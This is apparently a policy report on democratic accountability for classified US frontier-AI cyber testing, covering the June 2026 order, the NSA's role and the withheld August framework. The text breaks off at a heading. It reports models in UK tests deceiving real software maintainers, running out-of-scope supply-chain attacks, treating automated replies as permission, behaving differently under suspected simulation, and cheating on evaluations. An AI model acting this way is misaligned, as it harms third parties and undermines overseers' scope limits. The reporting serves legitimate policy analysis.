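# Democratic accountability for classified frontier AI testing and executive coordination

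## Who tests frontier AI in secret, and what accountability requires

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well the most capable AI models can attack computer systems. He also told them to design a voluntary procedure for AI companies to show such models to the government before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has the leading role because its director decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Officials finished the voluntary procedure's rules by the start of August, described them to selected companies, and declined to publish them.

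Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A model that writes good software can also find flaws in other people's software, and whoever finds a flaw first can either repair it or use it to break in. That is why an intelligence agency took an interest. It is also why many people outside the agency have a stake in its decisions, such as the hospital that runs the flawed software, the small AI company that wants to sell a competing model, and the researcher who thinks the test measures the wrong thing.

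### What a pre-release test is

In a pre-release capability test, a developer gives evaluators access to a model before customers get it, and they try to find out how much damage it could do if misused. To test cyber capabilities, they give it the tasks a human attacker would have to do: find a flaw in a program, write code to exploit it, and move between machines on a mock company network. They record which tasks the model completes and how much help it needed. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks and a fixed scoring method. A threshold is a score above which someone has decided in advance that some action should follow.

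Evaluators often want a version of the model that does not refuse requests. When a public chatbot declines to write an exploit, evaluators can't tell whether it is able to write one, and users have often talked models out of refusing. So developers frequently hand over versions with reduced safety guardrails, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, a May 2026 report on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian testing unit in the US Commerce Department. CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public could not yet use. It had just signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

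So the NSA did not close a system that had been open. The May agreements already allowed testing in classified environments, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for legislators. CAISI voluntarily published some findings but had stopped by August.

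Tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, disclosed in the summer of 2026 that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters. Outsiders can debate whether those choices were wise because the institute disclosed what happened. There is no public evidence of a similar incident in the NSA's classified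 tests, but no American rule would require anyone to disclose one as part of the pre-release review.

### What classification does

Classification is a legal status the government gives to information whose release it judges would damage national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the basic rules. To see classified material, a person needs a security clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility after a background check), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that particular material for official work. People with access must not disclose the material to anyone without it, even after they leave the job. Those who do can lose their clearance and with it their career, and the Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for passing national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it.

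In AI testing, an academic who suspects that a classified benchmark overstates what a model can do can't inspect the tasks. An engineer at an AI company who learns the classified score of her own company's model can't discuss it with a colleague who isn't cleared. A cleared person who finds a mistake in the scoring can do little except report it to her superiors.

Only part of the American arrangement is classified, though. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework, the rulebook for the voluntary review, was not. Secrecy law explains why the thresholds are undisclosed, but the White House has chosen to share the rulebook only with people it invites. These two kinds of secrecy need separate justifications, and much of the public argument since August has treated them as one.

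### Accountability, and three ways to lose it

The rulebook is one product of executive coordination, in which the White House and the departments steer AI companies and agencies through orders, agreements, meetings and requests, without a new statute. The June order is another example. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes two more: the Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, and the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Executive coordination is attractive because it is fast. Frontier models arrive every few weeks, and in July the Congressional Research Service could point only to proposed bills and a discussion draft on mandatory testing. But officials skip the stages at which other people normally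 get a say. Congress holds no vote, and a voluntary framework does not go through the public comment period that usually precedes a binding federal regulation.

Whether anyone can be called accountable under such an arrangement depends on what accountability means. Most of the academic literature now starts from the definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave in a 2007 article in the *European Law Journal*. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a legislature, a court, an auditor, a professional body or the public at an election. Every part of the definition must be met. Issuing a press release doesn't make an agency answer to the public, and a committee that asks hard questions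 but can't act on the answers is a weak forum.

Classified testing strains this relation in three places. The first is deliberation, in which the public and its representatives discuss what the rules should be, early enough and with enough information to change them. Deliberation failed on 4 August, when officials presented the framework to invited companies and told them that nobody else would see it, so people who might have objected to the rules could not find out what they were.

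Oversight is narrower. It means examination of the executive by a body that can demand information and impose consequences. Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported that the centre was still publishing nothing. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal reporting line is hard for a committee to examine because there may be no written order to demand.

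Contestability is the practical ability of an affected party or the public to challenge a decision and have it changed. The first step towards contesting what somebody does under a rule is to obtain the rule, and the legal nonprofit Protect Democracy was still at that step when it sued. On 7 August it had filed records requests with four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the legal authority for the programme and the terms of participation. According to the group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the agencies produced no documents. Hale (2026) reported the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

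Any one of these can exist without the others. Officials could fully brief a congressional committee behind closed doors and leave the public with nothing to deliberate about. A company could privately persuade the NSA to reverse a designation, in which case the decision was contestable for that company but hidden from its competitors. Publishing the rules, briefing Congress and creating an appeal therefore address different problems, and each does little to solve the other two.

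### Section 3 of the June order, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3 covers the testing system in less than a page.

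The section sets a 60-day deadline, which fell on 1 August, and assigns the work to three departments: the Treasury; the defence department (the Department of War in the order), acting through the director of the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They must consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director, as well as the president's science and technology assistant and the Commerce Department, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI, the government's civilian testing body, is part of that institute, so it is consulted only indirectly and has no task of its own.

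Under section 3(a), the three departments develop and maintain the classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Trump set no threshold himself and gave no further definition. The Congressional Research Service put this gap near the top of its list of points for Congress to consider. The departments are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", which the government judges for itself. Section 3 has no other provision for releasing results outside the government.

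The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the CISA director and other defence officials. He does not have to consult Commerce. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, which the previous sentence describes, or deciding that a particular model has crossed it. Most accounts read it as the second, and so does this report, but on either reading one official has the final say over who falls under the system. Even a longer list of such officials would not be a forum in Bovens's sense, because they are colleagues who serve the same president and can advise the director but can't reverse him.

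Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a company with a nearly ready model may ask the government whether the model meets the designation. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These requirements reasonably protect the company's secrets from leaking through the government, but they also add secrecy that is separate from classification.

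The order places the 30 days before the date on which the company plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though press accounts often wrongly describe them as ending at public release. The government therefore gets access first, then a group of chosen organisations, then everybody else. The order sets no limit on how long the middle stage may last.

The company and the government choose those trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as the kind of operators he wanted to help with cyber tools. If a model can find flaws quickly, defenders should have it before attackers do. But early access to the best model on the market is also worth a great deal of money, and the order contains no criteria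 for choosing partners, no requirement to name them, and no procedure for organisations that are refused.

The administration's claim to a light touch rests on section 3(c), under which nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. A company that skips the review breaks no rule in the order, and designation by itself imposes no duty on anyone. But the clause limits only what section 3 authorises and leaves other federal powers unchanged. In June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily, and companies will know this when they decide whether to volunteer for review.

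Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States". Presidents routinely include this sentence in nearly every executive order. Here it means that a company that thinks the NSA director misjudged its model can't sue on the ground that he departed from section 3, and neither can a bank that wanted to be a trusted partner. They would have to sue under some other law.

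The order also contains no duty to report. The agencies need not publish the framework or tell the public how many models they tested, how many crossed the threshold, or what they found. They need not report to Congress either, even in classified form, although American law commonly uses classified reports when a programme has to stay secret. Congress can still use its own powers to request information, but it has to know what to ask for.

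The voluntary design has weaknesses that don't depend on secrecy. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers might decline to take part, that narrow criteria might let important models through, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It added that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give hackers a new target. It also saw a potential benefit, since agencies that test a model early may catch vulnerabilities and ways to abuse it before the public gets it. An outsider with no figures on participation or results can't tell whether the system works in any of these respects.

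### NSPM-11, and the NSA as a customer

Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion document for the defence and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It sets out policy under the headings of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, with the most emphasis on adoption. Agencies are to give national security staff the most advanced frontier models from several suppliers "without delay". They are also to rewrite their procurement procedures within 120 days so that the government's models keep up with what the public can buy.

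Under the policy, the defence department, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence must write standard methods for testing and validating AI in national security work. They must submit these methods to two White House officials for review before publication, "where appropriate". The NSA's AI Security Center, together with other agencies, is to partner with willing companies to protect the companies' models from theft. These partnerships may include joint attack exercises, shared threat intelligence and help with vetting staff. The policy also requires a classified annex, which was due within 90 days, by 3 September.

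The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, and must report it in writing to two assistants to the president within 30 days. Several companies that sell to these agencies are among those the June order invites to volunteer their models. A firm with a large defence contract may reasonably wonder how voluntary its participation is, although there is no public evidence that any official has linked participation to contracts.

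Accountability in the memorandum means something different from what Bovens meant. Under that heading, Trump barred using AI to censor, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and made commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance at every level of command. An officer who ignores these obligations can lose his post, but responsibility runs up through the executive branch and ends with the president. The agencies' new policy on AI in national security systems must include reporting requirements, but the memorandum doesn't specify who receives the reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the memorandum's language on constitutional rights and privacy "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

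Taken together, the two documents make the NSA both an examiner of frontier models and a customer for them. Remarks by its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, at an event in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 August showed how close the roles are. He said the agency wanted "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*; remarks also summarised in ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). He also said that talks with developers were under way to carry out the White House directive on voluntary testing, and that the pace of improvement was pushing the agency to acquire and field the technology faster. He promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" the models' output for compliance with the law.

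He did not name the companies, confirm that any of them had given the NSA a model before release, or say whether the voluntary process was fully running. "All the models" is also much broader than the June order, which provides for government access only to models above the cyber threshold. He may have been speaking mainly as a buyer. An agency that uses these systems daily probably tests them better as a result, and such expertise is scarce in government. But an agency that wants a company's next model for its own work has reasons to stay on good terms with that company, so someone outside the agency ought to be able to check that this doesn't influence a designation.

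### How the August framework was finished and withheld

The administration more or less met its deadline. On 3 August an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, Constantin reported. White House staff discussed the framework with industry in meetings on Tuesday 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies as attending. Her sources spoke of a "current draft", so the text may not have been as final as the official had claimed. A source who spoke to Nolan remembered only a handful of companies in the room when the framework itself came up.

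Officials told the companies that the text would stay private. Semafor reported that the officials also announced plans for a public event later that month to promote it. Firms not at the meeting worried that they could hardly opt in to a review without knowing its terms.

The public knows the contents from people who attended, chiefly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. During the 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Various administration officials conduct the review, with no single office in charge.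 It remained unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, including whether foreign governments could.

If these accounts are right, the framework differs from the order it implements. The order's test is cyber capability against a classified threshold, while the framework's is national security risk in general, which could include biological weapons or much else, and applies only to closed models. The order gives the key determination to one named official, but the framework divides the review among several people in several places. That may bring in more expertise, but it also makes it harder for anyone with a complaint to identify the actor responsible, and Bovens's accountability relation requires an identifiable actor.

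The review excludes open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. Nolan criticized the exclusion for leaving out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although a voluntary American review could hardly have covered them before release. American companies that publish their models' weights also objected, fearing that customers might come to treat reviewed, closed models as "government-approved" and avoid the rest. These companies have not seen the wording that would determine whether their fear is justified.

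People who agree on little else about AI policy criticised the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for so important a technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" taking shape in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, argued that rules only the companies can read don't protect the public. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* focuses on favouritism. The group accused the administration of using regulatory power to play companies off against each other, and of retaliating against AI companies that limited how the government could use their products. These accusations come from a plaintiff against the administration,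 but secrecy is a problem even if they are false. When the rules are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether a review was fair, and an administration that acted fairly couldn't prove it.

One can argue for keeping the framework private. Companies may speak more candidly about a model's weaknesses if the terms of the conversation are private, and officials may want to try out a new procedure before committing to a public version. If readers could infer the classified threshold from parts of the framework, that would be a reason to withhold those parts. The White House made none of these arguments to Semafor or CBS News, and did not reply to either outlet's request for comment.

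CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework's text was still unpublished, with no sign of when it might be released. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. The little the public knew came from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the week before that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". No independent account of that process exists.

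The framework remained unpublished in mid-October, and by early December there was no press report of its release. It may have been released without coverage, but the press would probably have noticed a document so many people had asked for. The agencies involved can publish when they want to. On 16 October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology jointly issued ten recommended practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out in detail. After officials met the six Accord companies on 3 December, the White House issued a statement with the dates by which the companies had agreed to act, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

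## Deciding what has to be secret

The June order gives no reason for classifying the NSA's benchmark, so anyone judging the secrecy has to build the case for it from what testers, companies and commentators have written. The case is good for some of the material and poor for the rest.

### What secrecy protects

The most technical argument for secrecy is that publishing test questions can make the results unreliable. Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can repeat an answer without having the skill behind it. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set, and some families of models did noticeably worse on the new ones. Most of the strongest models did about equally well on both, so a leak doesn't always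 ruin a test. But if the questions in a test of dangerous skills were public, a developer who wanted to avoid the "covered" label could train its model to fail them.

Good tests also take a long time to replace. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking skill, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute at least learned from losing that test that a model was more capable than it had predicted, whereas a leak would have wasted the same five months of work without revealing anything about what models can do.

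A benchmark can also reveal what the government that wrote it knows and can do. If the NSA tests whether a model can find a software flaw that only the agency knows about, anyone who reads the task learns the flaw. Even a list of task types would show which attacks the agency takes seriously and, by omission, which ones it may be unable to carry out or detect. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, is a severe critic of the June order. But she accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

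Publishing test results can do damage too. A criminal could use a task-by-task breakdown to learn which model suits which stage of an attack, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which unreleased model is worth stealing. Anyone with an account could exploit a detailed description of a hole in a model's safeguards until the developer closed the hole.

Confidentiality can also make companies more candid with testers. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, so that the centre's staff could learn how the system worked. They later found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the released product that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI would probably not have shown its architecture to people who were free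 to publish it. Yet about two months later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the work, including the roughly 50% success rate of CAISI's trial attack. Confidentiality helped the testers, and it could be temporary. But companies choose which successes to publicise, and this case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a flaw it couldn't fix.

A Semafor columnist made an argument that no official has made in public. He thought critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding something, because there is nothing to hide yet. In his view, nobody fully understands how these models work, few people expect anyone to certify one as safe, and the companies know more about AI safety than the government does. He thought the review's practical use was to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could be useful for both cyberattack and cyberdefence,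 and any government would want to keep it private.

He may well be right about the value. Even a few weeks' warning could let defenders repair a system before attackers get the same model. But the argument covers only what the government learns and what it does with that knowledge. It gives no reason to hide the rules of the review, such as how a company applies or who chooses the trusted partners.

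### What Hickok objects to

Hickok's main complaint is about who is kept uninformed. She presumes that companies in the review will learn their own scores. The public won't see them, and the companies' own developers may not either if they lack clearances. Many of the security professionals who protect critical infrastructure won't see them either, even though the June order's stated purpose is to help them. Smaller AI companies, academics and journalists can't find out what the threshold is, how officials set it, or whether they apply it consistently. She also expects that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

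Even the companies may know less than she assumed. Taking part in the review is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking and may not be told the results. A company that doesn't know its model's score can't tell the NSA if the agency set the model up wrongly.

She compares the system with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria, take comments, or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because hostile intelligence services would certainly read a published cyber benchmark and could adapt to it, whereas publishing the approval criteria for cancer drugs doesn't change how tumours behave. Export controls are a fairer comparison, since the government publishes those rules even though hostile readers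 study them closely.

### Whether officials could defend the secrecy in public

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. Read too literally, this test rules out things that almost everyone accepts. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia. If the police announced the date, the mafiosi would hide, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The usual fix is to state the principle more generally. The police can say openly that they keep the dates of raids secret without undermining the raids. But almost any action can pass the test if its principle is vague enough, and "the government may keep secrets that protect the nation" would pass for any programme.

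The political theorist Dennis Thompson applied this kind of reasoning to democratic government in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), describing a conflict that "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself" (quoted in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, 2007). Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they don't know about. But they may also want policies that only work in secret, and officials can't ask them to approve the details without spoiling the policy. Thompson thought citizens might well consent to such policies if they had the opportunity (discussed in *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*). But any official who keeps a secret can claim that citizens would consent, so he required an actual public justification. Officials may keep the content of a policy secret if they decide in the open that it should be secret and give reasons that people can dispute.

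Necessity alone would not meet that standard. The American Philosophical Association's blog (Blog of the APA, 2026) discusses the Polish leaders who helped with the secret American programme of moving terrorism suspects between countries because they thought their security depended on it. It accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but raises the question of whether necessity is enough to make it a legitimate use of democratic authority.

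The classified benchmark meets about half of Thompson's standard. Trump announced it in a published order, so the public can criticize the decision to classify it. But he gave no reasons, although Hickok stated a good one in a single sentence without putting anyone at risk. The August framework does worse because officials have never publicly defended withholding it.

Semafor's head-start argument raises a different problem. If the review's main purpose were to help government hackers, but officials presented it as protection for hospitals and banks, the public would be judging the programme by the wrong purpose. The Stanford entry describes a similar case, in which courts aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice. Such a policy works only if people don't know about it. There is no evidence that the government is misleading anyone this way, but it could remove the doubt by listing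 every purpose for which it may use a submitted model. The June order already calls for terms on "use" in each company's agreement, and those terms could be public.

### Deep and shallow secrets

It matters a great deal whether people know that a secret exists. In their 1996 book *Democracy and Disagreement*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson called a secret shallow when citizens know that officials are withholding something but not what it says, and deep when citizens don't know there is anything to ask about. They took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had used it for private dealings such as contracts.

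*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out. In Pozen's running example, the CIA plots to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The secret is very deep if only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know. It becomes shallower when some Justice Department lawyers learn of it, even though the public still knows nothing, because the lawyers' job is to ask whether the plot is legal.

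People who know about a shallow secret can request the documents, sue for them, or vote against whoever is hiding them, but none of these options works for a deep secret. Pozen points out that records laws and courts depend on somebody bringing a request, and nobody can request what they have never heard of. He adds that a popular vote to allow deep secrets wouldn't solve the problem, because people can't rationally consent to actions they will have no way to learn about.

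On this scale, the benchmark is a shallow secret. Anyone can read in the Federal Register that it exists, what it measures and which agencies maintain it. The August framework is also shallow, since many people have described it. Individual reviews are much deeper. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because Altman mentioned it. If the NSA designated another model and the company kept quiet, no journalist would know to ask. A serious accident during a classified test could be deeper still.

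Officials could reply that everyone knows reviews take place, so no particular review comes as a surprise. Pozen anticipates this kind of reply when he says that hardly any secret is deep at a high enough level of generality. The sensible level of generality is probably the one at which somebody could act on the information. Knowing that the government has reviewed some models doesn't help a bank decide whether to buy a particular one.

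His remedy, which he calls second-order disclosure, is for Congress to require the executive to reveal the types of action it takes, the reasons, the procedures and the legal authority, while letting it withhold the specifics. One version follows Sweden, where departments list their documents in an official register even when they refuse to release them. For frontier models, that could mean a public list of completed reviews without their contents. *Secret Law* (2018), a law journal article on rules that governments keep from the public, has a related principle that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law. Under that principle, the NSA could keep its test items secret but would have to disclose which kinds of model are subject to them.

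A shallow secret can still hide wrongdoing, and the legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon has criticised her field for paying too little attention to those that conceal illegal conduct. A register would only be a start, because the NSA could apply the benchmark unfairly for years while everyone knew it existed.

### Two cases of partial openness

American export controls show that a government can publish a technical threshold even when the people it wants to stop will read it. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached two published thresholds, one for computing performance and one, set at 600 gigabytes per second, for the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a chip that met the performance threshold but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the department dropped the data-speed test, so a performance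 score of 4,800 was enough to trigger the controls. The score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia then designed another chip that fell below the new threshold.

Publishing the figures allowed Chinese buyers, for about a year, to get chips that the department would rather have kept from them. But it also let exporters work out whether they needed a licence, and let outsiders see the loophole and argue about it. When the department closed the loophole, it published the new figures too.

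The precedent applies only in part, because publishing a model's test questions spoils the measurement, whereas publishing a speed limit for chips doesn't change how fast they are. Officials could still publish a description of the capability that triggers designation, such as taking over a defended company network without human help, while keeping the questions and the exact passing score secret.

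UK AISI has gone further and published results. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulation, tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. Astra went through with an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the institute tested Astra before its public release and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The attacks were on targets outside the scope of the assignment, and none reached a live system. When testers rewrote the instructions to make the scope explicit, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

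Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The institute named simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The 29.2% figure therefore doesn't predict what customers will see, and OpenAI's normal safeguards are meant to block the behaviour. But a company that plans to give the model access to its code has good reason to want the number, and publishing it doesn't show attackers how to cause the behaviour.

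The Zero Energy results answer most of the objection that this measured Astra's willingness to break rules, whereas the NSA is trying to measure the most harm a model could do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the simulated research network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168. UK AISI gave the starting conditions and many caveats, including that safeguards were disabled, there were no human defenders, and the network was small and unlike those of most real organisations.

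Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security design. The centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that is Britain's counterpart to the NSA. It used the published results to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which would have been much harder if the results were secret. The centre evidently thought it could discuss hacking scores in public. But Zero Energy simulated a fictional company, while the NSA may test models on undisclosed flaws or its own techniques, and it would be reckless to discuss those tests as openly.

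### Sorting the items

The table sorts eight things that the present system keeps secret or lets officials keep secret. Delay means publishing later, banding means publishing a range or category instead of an exact figure, and redaction means publishing a document without its sensitive passages. The sorting is a judgement based on public evidence, and someone with access to the NSA's tests might move an item or two.

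| Item | What an adversary gains | What the public loses if it stays secret | What would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | A great deal: answers to train on, perhaps unknown flaws | The chance to find faulty tasks | Secrecy while in use; delayed release of retired tasks with no live flaw in them |
| Methods | Little from the general design, more from special tools | Any basis for interpreting a score | Redaction |
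| Threshold | Little from a description in words; an exact score invites developers to aim just below it | Knowledge of which models qualify | Banding |
| Scores | A guide to attacks if broken down by task, otherwise little | Warning of new dangers, and a check on companies' claims | Banding, after a short delay |
| Fact of a review | Before release, a hint that a model is worth stealing | The ability to ask about it | Delay until release |
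| Length of a review | Almost nothing once it is over | Evidence of favouritism, or of rushed testing | Delay until release, then the exact dates |
| Outcome | A useful lead if a weakness remains open | Knowledge of whether anything changed | Delay until repair, with redaction of the weakness |
| Partner list | A list of organisations to rob | Evidence of who got an advantage, and why | Criteria and numbers at once, names after early access ends |

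The NSA can disclose how much computing it allows a model to use and how it deals with cheating without revealing a test task. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing changes a model's measured capability, and it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the NSA published only a band such as "high", without these details, readers couldn't compare the result with anybody else's.

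The partner list is the hardest item to decide on. Early access should help small hospitals and local utilities in particular, but many of them couldn't defend a powerful hacking tool against a determined thief, so naming them during the early period could be dangerous. Once the model is on general sale, a thief has little reason to steal it from them, but a rejected applicant still has good reason to ask why a competitor got it first.

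The best objection to sorting item by item is that facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. Someone who learns that a company has a model in review, that the review has run for 29 days and that a certain laboratory is a partner may guess a lot about an unannounced model. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic problem. The worry is fair while the model is unreleased, which is why most of the rows rely on delay, but it can't justify permanent secrecy about a product that anyone can buy.

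### What the classification order forbids

Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, already covers much of this. The June order doesn't amend it, though a president can replace it by signing another order. An official may classify information only if it falls into a listed category and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause. Test items built on secret flaws should qualify easily. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified. When they do classify it, they must set a date or event for declassification, so the NSA could use the model's public release as that event without waiting for a new law.

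Under Section 1.7, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. If the NSA found that it had mis-scored a company's model, it could not lawfully classify the correction to avoid embarrassment. If it favoured some trusted partners over others, it could not classify the list of favoured partners to protect their lead.

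UK AISI has shown that a testing body can survive admitting mistakes. It disclosed that the real-world attacks during its summer evaluation occurred in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, and that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In December it reported that a misconfiguration in Zero Energy had given the models a better starting position than intended, so readers could discount the result.

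American officials may not classify information to hide mistakes, but outsiders find it hard to prove that anyone has broken this rule. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the government refused to give the accident report to the widows of civilians on board, arguing that this would endanger military secrets. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953 without reading the report. When relatives obtained it around 2000, they found that it described poor maintenance but not the secret equipment. They went back to court, but the judges declined to call the original claim a fraud.

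People therefore look for indirect signs of overclassification. The number of classification decisions is a poor sign because it includes a great deal of routine copying. Pozen cites more than 23 million decisions in the 2008 fiscal year, then a record. Reversals are better evidence. Over its history, the federal panel that hears appeals over classified documents has released all or part of most of the documents it has decided on. Another sign is a document marked secret throughout, since the order tells officials to mark each portion separately. In AI testing, an even simpler sign is the classification of a finding that is already public. If the NSA classified a finding about Astra that UK AISI had already published, it would have to explain what damage a second publication could do.

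Pozen also mentions a proposal that presidents publish a notice whenever they modify or waive a published executive order. Without such a duty, outsiders can't be certain that agencies still follow the published classification rules. Those rules also limit only classification, so section 1.7 doesn't prohibit officials from withholding the unclassified August framework to avoid embarrassment or to help a favoured company.

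## Putting pre-release review under law

If the White House published the August framework, companies would learn the rules of the review but not whether they could safely ignore them. Formally, they can, because section 3(c) of the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. The best evidence of what "voluntary" means in practice comes from two cases in June and July 2026, before officials had finished the framework.

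### How Fable 5 went out of use

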